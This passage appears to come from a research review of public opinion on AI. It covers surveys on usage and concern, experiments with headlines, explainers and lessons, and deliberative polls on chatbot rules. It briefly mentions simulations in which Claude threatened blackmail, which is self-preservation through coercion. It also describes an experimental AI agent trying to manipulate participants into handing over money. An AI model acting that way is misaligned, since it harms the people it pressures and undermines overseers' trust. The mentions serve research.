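People who had heard a lot about AI were more hopeful than others but hardly less fearful, much like the high scorers on the Taiwanese test. Their pessimism about society differed from other people's by two points, so a 22-point rise in awareness would change the national figure for pessimism by less than half a point.

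In the polls reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), however, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Something other than self-rated knowledge must therefore have affected concern during the fall, the rise or both.

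### Daily users and people who never use AI

The survey organisation NORC offers the most useful comparison by frequency of use. For NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), it asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives, and whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse |
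|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 19% | 65% |

Daily users were 34 percentage points less likely than people who never use AI to expect it to make society worse. But occasional users were almost as pessimistic as people who never use it. Either people need a lot of experience with AI before it reassures them, or the people who like AI when they try it are the ones who become daily users.

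Gallup has found gaps of similar size on other questions. In *AI*, a 2025 poll, it asked respondents whether AI is the latest in a long line of useful advances or a new kind of threat. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup asked more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 how AI makes them feel.

| | Daily users | Never use AI | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have at least some trust in information from AI | 80% | 20% | NORC |
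| See AI as just the latest advance | 71% | 35% | Gallup, adults |
| Feel hopeful about AI | 38% | 2% | Gallup, ages 14 to 29 |
| Feel anxious about AI | 28% | 60% | Gallup, ages 14 to 29 |
| Feel angry about AI | 18% | 59% | Gallup, ages 14 to 29 |

Frequent users are more positive than other people about some effects of AI and more worried about others. In a Gallup (2025) survey, people who had used five or six kinds of AI product in the past week were more positive than others about AI in medicine, but more negative about its effect on misinformation, which 75% of them expected to get worse. YouGov found that avid users of generative AI trusted it more than users in general did (82% compared with 69%) but were slightly more concerned about its accuracy (63% compared with 59%). Pew's experts showed a similar pattern.

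Chatbot users can weigh personal benefits against their worries. In Pew's 2026 survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. People who don't use chatbots lack this experience, though they may benefit from other people's use without noticing.

There is less evidence on regulation. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whether people would trust an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress more on regulating AI. Adults overall preferred Congress by 34% to 26%, while daily users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. The same share of both groups chose Congress, but fewer daily users were unsure (about 22%, compared with 40%). The question doesn't show whether daily users want looser rules, since someone who wants strict rules could still trust a chief executive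 more than a politician to write them.

Worry keeps some people from using AI, so none of these gaps shows that using it makes people less worried. When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots for their reasons, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major one, and 45% said the same about not trusting chatbots to be accurate.

Differences in education and age don't explain the gap. In NORC's survey, 78% of graduates used AI personally, compared with 50% of people with a high school education or less, but the two groups were about equally likely to expect AI to make society worse (54% and 52%). Age probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because young adults use AI more than older people and, in Pew's survey, are also more pessimistic about its effect on society. Income could explain a percentage point or two of the gap. Pew found that upper-income adults are more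 likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots (66% compared with 41%) and less likely to expect AI to harm society (33% compared with 40%).

### Why concern hasn't fallen as use has spread

Gallup concluded from its 2025 poll that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow". Even if using AI does reassure people, wider use would probably increase acceptance only slightly.

NORC's three groups of users can be combined into one by weighting each group by its size. On average, 48% of users expected AI to make society worse, 17 points fewer than among people who never use it. If those two percentages stay fixed, the national figure depends only on how many people use AI. Pew's figures for chatbot use, 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026, give:

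2024: 0.67 × 65 + 0.33 × 48 ≈ 59.4%

2026: 0.51 × 65 + 0.49 × 48 ≈ 56.7%

A 16-point rise in use therefore lowers pessimism by 0.16 × 17 ≈ 2.7 points. If the gap were 20 points instead of 17, the drop would be 3.2 points. Changes this small are hard to detect because sampling error can make two Pew surveys differ by about three points. Anything else that made people slightly more worried over the same two years would also have cancelled them out.

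Even 2.7 points may be too much, because the calculation assumes that new users come to feel like existing ones. They may just bring their worries with them. Take an invented population of 100 adults in which nobody ever changes their mind:

| | People | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Already use AI | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Start using it this year | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Never start | 50 | 30 (60%) |

At first, 40% of users (12 out of 30) and 57% of non-users (40 out of 70) are worried. After the 20 newcomers start using AI, 44% of users (22 out of 50) and 60% of non-users (30 out of 50) are worried. The gap is 16 or 17 points in both years, as in NORC's data, but the total stays at 52 out of 100 people. The spread of AI has had no effect on concern, although a pollster who looked only at the two groups would conclude that both had become more worried.

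NORC's figures moved this way between August and November 2025. The share expecting AI to make society worse rose from about 45% to 48% among users and from 61% to 65% among people who never use it. These changes are small enough to be chance. The national figure also rose, from 51% to 54%, and if that rise was real, movement between groups can't be the only explanation.

People can also find AI useful themselves and still think it is bad for everyone else. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 American adults for Elon University in May 2026. Weekly use of chatbots and similar tools had grown from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65%. Among users, 42% thought AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% thought it had worsened it. But among all adults, 55% were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15%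 were confident.

In that survey, 69% of adults said AI would weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat, but only 35% hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. Even if all of those non-users were worried, at least 34% of adults were both worried and weekly users, which is just over half of all weekly users.

This makes sense because people learn little about many of the risks from using AI themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals learns whether its recipes are good, but not whether AI will put her neighbour out of work or flood an election with fake videos.

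Expectations about jobs have also worsened. McClain and Park found that the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. If growing use lowered concern by about three points over those two years, worries like this could easily have offset that drop.

The spread of AI hasn't reduced demand for regulation either. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at about the same time, 65% said the government had done too little. In August, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It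 in Charge* (2026).

### Adults under 30

Young adults don't easily fit the view that familiarity with AI reduces concern. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 66% have heard a lot about them, the highest shares of any age group. Daily use is about as common among people under 30 (31%) as among those aged 30 to 49 (34%), and much rarer among people over 65 (7%).

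Young adults are also the most likely to think AI will harm society, at 48%, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. The gap is partly because more older people are unsure. Among those with an opinion, 52% of young adults and 44% of people aged 65 and over think AI will harm society.

In 2022, only 29% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026 the figure was 55%, and only 11% were more excited than concerned. The table compares changes in concern with changes in chatbot use since 2024:

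| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 and 2026 | Change (points) | More concerned than excited, 2024 and 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 55%, 66% | +11 | 39%, 55% | +16 |
| 30 to 49 | 41%, 61% | +20 | 47%, 51% | +4 |
| 50 to 64 | 25%, 42% | +17 | 56%, 47% | −9 |
| 65 and over | 12%, 23% | +11 | 59%, 59% | 0 |

Chatbot use grew equally among the youngest and oldest adults, but concern rose sharply in one group and not at all in the other. Based on NORC's 17-point gap, the 17-point rise in use among people aged 50 to 64 would explain only about three points of their nine-point drop in concern, though this group seems to offer the best evidence that use reassures people. Use grew slightly more among people aged 30 to 49, who became a little more concerned, if anything.

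Greater awareness doesn't explain the latest rise in concern among young adults either. The share of them who had heard a lot about AI grew from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The share was 61% in February 2026, yet young adults' concern had risen by eight points since the 2025 survey.

In Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29, daily users of AI were still the least anxious about it. The share who felt anxious was 32 percentage points lower among them than among people who never use AI. But daily users too had become less enthusiastic. The share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year, to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points, to 38%.

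Young people were using AI about as often as the year before, so an influx of reluctant new users probably isn't the reason. At least some of those who use it most must have become less enthusiastic about it. Their anger and anxiety didn't clearly change, but anger among all young people rose from 22% to 31%, so most of the increase must have come from those who use AI less than daily.

Worry about work is a plausible cause. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that young people are angrier because AI is hurting the prospects of entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. Other survey results fit this explanation. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Among employed young people in Gallup's survey, the share who think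 the risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

But adults under 30 are no more likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs. If jobs explain why young people have become more worried while people aged 50 to 64 have become less so, it is probably because young people have more to lose. They have decades of work ahead of them, while a 62-year-old may retire before AI can do his job.

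Experience with AI may also have given young people new worries. Among adults under 30, 20% say chatbots hurt their own creativity and 25% say chatbots help it. Only 66% of this age group use chatbots, so the 20% amounts to about three in ten young users, compared with about one in ten users aged 65 and over. In Gallup's survey, eight in ten young people thought AI tools were likely to make it harder for them to learn in the future. Many of them are students or recently were, and have seen how easily a chatbot can do an assignment for them, so worrying about AI for this reason doesn't show a lack of knowledge about it.

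### Individuals and countries

Comparisons between countries also seem to contradict comparisons between people. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people with less education and people who use the internet less tended to be more worried about AI, which could suggest that worry comes from unfamiliarity. But the United States, where awareness of AI is high, was among the most worried countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern was lower in many of the other 24.

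Both patterns can hold at once, as two invented countries show:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use the internet heavily | 80% | 40% |
| Worried among heavy internet users | 45% | 25% |
| Worried among everyone else | 65% | 45% |
| Worried overall | 49% | 37% |

In each country, heavy internet users are 20 points less worried than other people there. Heavy users make up 80% of country A and 40% of country B, which lowers country A's average worry by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points relative to country B's. But something else about country A raises worry by 20 points in both groups, so country A is still 12 points more worried overall.

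Concluding from national averages alone that using the internet makes people worry about AI would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for whole groups. Gallup's suggestion that acceptance may follow use risks the opposite mistake. It predicts a change in the whole country from a difference between individuals, which works only if nothing else changes much.

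Distrust of the people in charge of AI could raise concern across a whole country, whatever its people know about the technology. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. News coverage, the job market and earlier experience with technology companies could also raise concern. Some of the difference between countries may have nothing to do with AI, because a survey question can sound stronger in one language than in another, and people in some countries are more willing to admit they are worried.

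The same reasoning applies to comparisons between age groups and between years, which differ in many ways besides how much people use AI. Those differences can easily outweigh a reassuring effect of a few points.

Following the same people over time, as Sekhon's study of voters did, would better test whether using AI reassures them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in early 2026 and again that summer. Researchers could use its data to compare people who started using AI between the two interviews with people who were equally worried at the start but still hadn't used it by the second.

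## Experiments that give people information about AI risk

Following the same people over time still wouldn't explain why some of them started using AI or reading about it. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher randomly chooses who gets the information.

Suppose 2,000 people take part in an experiment, half of them already worried about AI, and a coin flip decides whether each person reads an article about it. Illustrators who fear for their income will be split roughly evenly between the two groups, and so will teenagers who love chatbots. With about 1,000 people per group, the shares who were already worried will rarely differ by more than four or five percentage points. If the share who are worried afterwards is ten points higher among those who read the article, the article almost certainly caused some of that difference.

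*AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found that students with higher AI literacy were less anxious about AI, and *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* found the same for trainee teachers, but both papers warn that teaching people about AI might not calm them. In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, 34 trainee teachers took a course that included AI, and their average anxiety barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.74. This is a weak test because, with so few people, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.33 to a rise of 0.44, and because the figures compare the trainees only with themselves before the course.

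### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

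Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophe, another about AI's present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

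| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | 0.28* | | 0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | 0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | 0.18* | | 0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | 0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | 0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is 7% of that scale's range, and the rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3%.

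Only the May fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the corrected 5% level. The June experiment found no such fall, and its sampling error makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Averaged across the two months, the perceived impact of present harms fell by roughly 0.15 points and their perceived likelihood rose by about 0.2, so the two changes largely cancel out.

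In February, the catastrophe headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. This effect was about two-thirds as large as their effect on how capable AI seemed of causing catastrophe. Perhaps any alarming story makes AI seem more powerful or more sinister in general. In June, people in all four groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. For the headlines about present harms and benefits, the article charts average ratings but gives no coefficients.

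The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts from these problems in politics, because people can raise one worry on a rating scale without lowering another, whereas a regulator with ten staff has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the result leaves open how such talk affects funding and regulators' attention.

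### Explainers compared with warnings

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans without a computing background between January and May 2026 and randomly gave each of them one of several packets of seven or eight pages. Some packets explained recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. Others explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts about AI's dangers, including a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and a report on simulations in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened blackmail.

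The researchers wanted to know whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, such as "how they think", so they wrote each explainer in two versions. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views. The content did, as the published averages show when the two versions are combined:

| Packet | Readers | Change in view of AI's effect on society | Worry about losing control of AI, after reading |
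|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | 381 | +0.08 | 2.46 |
| Language models | 337 | +0.13 | 2.85 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.40 | 3.07 |

Both outcomes use five-point scales. A positive change means a more favourable view, and a higher score in the last column means more worry. The warnings lowered readers' opinion of AI by a tenth of the scale's range, while the explainers raised it slightly.

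Hou and colleagues were asking a different question, so they don't compare the packets on loss of control. They also used different statements before and after the reading, so the change within a group means little. But the groups can be compared with each other after the reading, because they all answered the same statements then and had all averaged about 3.2 on the earlier ones. People who read about language models ended up about 0.4 points more worried about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems, which is far more than chance would produce. Their level of worry was much closer to that of the people who read the warnings.

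A likely reason is that the language model packet included an article explaining that nobody fully understands how these models work. That fact supports one of the statements people rated afterwards, that AI may increasingly act in ways "not fully understood by anyone". The packet also included OpenAI's announcement of a model that it compared to PhD students, so readers learned what AI can do as well as how it works. But every group read something, so the gap could partly come from the other packet making its readers calmer.

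Readers of the language model packet therefore became slightly more positive about AI overall, but they worried more about control than readers of the other explainer did. Experts and well-informed members of the public also express both hope and worry in several surveys. Because this experiment assigned readers at random, the information is much more likely to be the cause here.

The warnings also made people less confident that testing can make AI safe, but there was moderate evidence that they did not change views on AI replacing human workers. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a set of survey experiments with Chinese internet users, suggests that the type of risk also matters. All three risks it covered were associated with lower acceptance of generative AI, but the risk of losing one's own property had the strongest effect, and technical and ethical conflicts had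 the weakest.

### Lessons on how AI works

A lesson should teach people more than an explainer because it makes them practise instead of just reading something once. In the tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between acceptable responses based on which one earns a higher reward.

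Among the trial's 274 participants, those who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55 out of 70 on average, compared with 51 for those who watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell about equally in both groups, but because every participant had a lesson, it's impossible to be sure that the lessons lowered it.

The tutorial did seem to change people's behavior. Afterwards, an AI agent tried to get each participant to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The odds of it succeeding were 42% lower among people who had taken the tutorial, though this result is only just statistically significant at the 5% level. People can evidently become more careful with AI without losing more trust in it than others do. But the tutorial also contained examples of manipulation, so the caution may have come from those rather than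 from learning how models work.

Teaching people about AI can also make them like it more. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared conventional instruction with learning through experience. Attitudes to AI rose from 3.43 to 3.70 among the 62 people who had conventional instruction. They rose by 0.13 among the 66 who learned through experience, which could be chance. The difference between the two gains is small, so the study doesn't establish that one method improves attitudes more than the other.

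None of these results suggests that learning how AI works makes people much more or much less worried about it in general. But the studies of lessons measured trust and attitudes, and someone can trust a chatbot's answers a little less without fearing for their job or for humanity.

### Forecasts of what AI will do

The effect of telling people how capable AI may soon become can be hard to predict. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast.

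Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment. But according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss. If people worried more about nearer dangers, the 2026 forecast should have had the largest effect. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible. That would make sense, since the survey took place in March 2024, less than two years before 2026. But the result could also be due to chance, since they tested three dates.

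A forecast of this kind mixes information about what AI can do with a warning about what may go wrong, because it presents a capability as a threat to jobs. The same capability could be presented as good news. A nurse who reads that AI will soon handle her paperwork also learns about its abilities, but she would probably react differently from one who reads that it will replace her.

### Information and direct experience

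A field experiment compared the effects of information and experience. Researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans for online tasks and randomly assigned them a human or algorithmic boss that either followed their preferences about the work or went against them. The workers also received positive information about AI, negative information about AI, or information unrelated to AI.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports that information changed whether people wanted governments to use AI in making decisions, but good or bad experiences with an algorithm did not. Sceptical workers became more supportive after reading that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent, while reading about risks such as racial bias lowered support.

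Daily users of AI are much less worried than people who never use it. This experiment gives some reason to doubt that experience explains the difference, but the evidence is limited. Having an algorithm assign a few tasks is very different from using a chatbot every day for a year, and the workers' views on government decisions don't measure general worry about AI.

The workers' opinions were still different days later. This is the best evidence here that information can have more than a momentary effect, though a few days is short. Hoes and Gilardi, like Hou and colleagues, measured people's views in the same session as the reading, and Menon and Zhang surveyed each person only once.

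### Support for regulation

Concern and support for regulation don't always move together in these experiments:

| What people learn | Effect on views of AI | Effect on support for policies |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Slightly more favourable, or no clear change | No direct evidence |
| AI may soon replace many workers | More worry about unemployment | No clear change |
| AI can benefit the environment | More optimism | Less support for regulation |
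| AI decisions can be biased | Less support for government use of AI | No direct evidence |

The third row comes from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which tested positive and negative messages about AI's environmental effects on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message also raised support for subsidising AI adoption. People who learn that a technology does good may see rules as an obstacle to it, though many experts expect benefits and also want rules.

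Menon and Zhang found that worry about unemployment can rise without increasing support for limits on automation, a universal basic income or money for retraining. The rise in worry was modest, so any effect on policy views may have been too small to detect. People can also worry about losing their jobs and doubt that any of these policies would help. Readers of Hou and colleagues' warnings might even have less faith in a law if testing is the main safeguard it offers.

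Little research addresses whether learning about AI's dangers makes people want stricter rules. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance in May 2024, but their article doesn't discuss the answers. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, should help answer the question. It randomly assigns people to watch different videos about technology and work, and its outcomes include support for AI regulation.

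These results also point to a limitation of the informed-public simulation based on the seven-country quiz. The simulation predicts slightly more support for regulation if everyone knew more about AI, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of knowledge. Support could fall instead if people learned mostly about AI's benefits.

### Answers given to please

People in an experiment can often guess what the researchers expect. Someone who reads eight pages about AI's dangers and then sees a question she answered half an hour earlier may feel she ought to change her answer. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect.

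Some evidence suggests that participants were not simply trying to please the researchers. Hou and colleagues' participants did not become gloomier about jobs, as they probably would have if they had only been trying to sound alarmed. In the field experiment, people answered days after the reading, when they had less reason to go along with it. But neither result completely rules out a wish to please, which could most easily produce small effects such as the 0.13 for the language model explainer.

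Hou and colleagues also excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That removed 16% of those who read about language models but only 3% of those who read about dangers, so the remaining groups are no longer purely the result of random assignment. The groups' similar scores before the reading suggest that this made little difference.

Brief exposure could make the effects look too small as well as too large. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines in the experiment, but ChatGPT had already been in the news for more than a year. The comparison therefore measures the effect of reading five more headlines, not the effect of all media coverage of AI.

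### Persuasion and knowledge

A text can change someone's mind without making them better informed. For example, an article falsely claiming that AI had already caused a nuclear accident would raise concern. True statements can also mislead if the writer picks only those that support one side.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out how to mobilise the public. They argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting engagement, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. These results help campaigners choose effective messages, but they aren't evidence of whether the concern is justified.

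*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the host and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

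| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because the talk taught them something, since they had the most to learn, or because it merely persuaded them, since they were the least likely to know the replies to its arguments. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The row for experts rests on only two people who changed their answers.

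There was no control group either, and the audience had chosen to attend. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the average rise among those who stayed is too high. The organisers also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after hearing the case for it.

The more careful experiments have the same problem with their choice of material. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study could answer factual questions about the warnings they read, so they had learned something, but the researchers had picked those warnings because they were alarming. The "neutral" explainers included publicity from companies that sell AI products or chips. A better test of knowledge would be to give people the strongest material on both sides and see whether their views still changed. Discussion forums with balanced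 briefings try to do roughly this.

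## Public opinion before and after deliberation on AI

A deliberative poll is a way of finding out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. It has four steps:

1. A polling firm surveys a sample of people chosen to resemble the population.
2. The participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
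3. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and put questions to a panel of experts with competing views.
4. They answer the survey again.

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after giving them information, whereas an informed-public simulation only estimates what they would think if they knew more. The poll also provides far more information than a few headlines or an eight-page packet. Participants often learn a measurable amount and average opinion can change substantially, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses results from one of these polls to judge how chatbots influence people's views.

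The better polls also have a control group, which answers both surveys but does nothing in between. As Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, explain, answering a survey can itself make people reconsider their views, and events between the two surveys can change everyone's mind. Subtracting the control group's change removes both:

effect of deliberating = participants' change − control group's change

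### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023. In the poll, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot should tell people it is a machine and whether it should be allowed to act as a romantic partner (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Software ran the video discussions, managing the queue to speak and prompting people who had stayed quiet. The control group had 1,108 people.

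Participants took a five-question quiz before and after the forum. One question asked what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to make things up). The first row of the table gives the change in the average share of correct answers, and the other rows give changes in the share of participants who held each view, all in percentage points:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
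| Correct quiz answers | +4 | +11 | +9 | +9 |
| AI has a positive impact | +4 | +5 | +9 | +5 |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | +3 | +4 | +11 | +12 |
| Chatbots raise concerns about privacy | +2 | +10 | +7 | +2 |
| Chatbots will cost students their ability to think critically | −7 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Chatbots spread more fake news | −8 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Oppose chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | +14 | +13 | +11 | +16 |

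In all four countries, participants became more positive about AI overall but also more likely to see problems with bias and privacy. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the pattern is similar to the one among Pew's experts.

Learning more was not clearly linked to becoming more hopeful. Germans learned the most and Spaniards became the most hopeful, but four countries are too few to establish much. Trying chatbots may also have affected participants' views, because the share who had ever used one rose by 7 to 12 points between the first survey and the second.

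The participants knew more by the end but were still not well informed. American participants did best on the second quiz, yet they got only half the answers right on average. Just 24% of them knew what kind of data language models learn from, although the answer was in their briefing.

### What the control group changes

Some of the changes in opinion had little to do with deliberating. The table compares participants with the control group on two proposals, which people rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support):

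| Proposal and country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let chatbots respond to emotional cues if the user knows, Brazil | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| The same, Germany | +0.40 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
| Let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| The same, United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Brazil, support for chatbots that respond to emotions rose as much among people in the control group, who only answered the survey twice, as among those who took part in the forum, so the forum does not appear to explain the rise. In the United States, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell among people who deliberated, but it also fell more than a third as much among people who did not.

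Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes in opinion with a control group's on 36 proposals in four countries, and found 30 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberating did change some opinions. The share of participants who think AI has a positive impact also rose by 4 to 9 points. But there was no control group comparison for that question, so some of the rise may have come from answering it twice.

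Goyal and colleagues used the same forum to test whether participants had really reconsidered their views or had all drifted in one direction. They compared every pair of people before and after, using a measure called Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each rating rises by one point, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If the first two people swap ratings, one pair reverses and τ falls to (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. On 93% of the questions, τ was lower among participants than in the control group, so deliberation changed who agreed with whom. This is consistent with people thinking about the arguments for themselves, although confusion could also reshuffle their answers.

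### Firmer about consent, looser about other things

Participants became both more hopeful about AI and firmer about some rules, mostly those concerning consent. Among Americans, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 44% to 34%. Support for allowing it if users know and can delete their history rose from 67% to 78%.

On other questions, participants wanted looser rules than before. The share of American participants who thought a chatbot should say it is a machine every time it answers fell from 34% to 19%, as more of them decided that an occasional reminder or a notice at registration would be enough. German participants became more willing to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, even after subtracting the control group's change. Deliberation seems to have moved people towards allowing things with conditions, whether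 they had first wanted stricter or looser rules.

After deliberation, 61% of participants in Germany thought AI had a positive impact and 62% opposed the secret use of past conversations, so at least 23% must have held both views.

These 36 proposals were about how companies should design chatbots, not whether governments should regulate AI. Someone who wants a chatbot to ask permission may not want a law that requires it. The Stanford lab took up legal rules more directly in October 2025, with *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In that poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about work, healthcare and housing.

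### Later forums on AI agents

The lab and Meta held another forum in October 2024 about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The 887 participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and the control group had 1,033 people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

The results were much like those of the year before. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants in several countries became much more likely to believe that AI is beneficial. Participants also wanted agents to be open about what they do and to ask for consent. After deliberating, fewer people agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, but fewer also agreed that AI will make people less lonely, a claim that had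 gained support in the 2023 forum.

In India, hope and caution rose together. Serban found in *Deliberating AI in India* that support for agents that nudge their users grew significantly, while support for agents acting on their own fell when users couldn't see what the agents were doing. Approval rose most, by 17.9%, for letting users choose and update what an agent remembers.

In November 2025, a third forum on generative AI brought together 503 people from India and the United States, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joining Meta as partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked the idea of AI agents doing low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to get the user's approval before completing an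 action. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

### Briefings and arguments in Maryland

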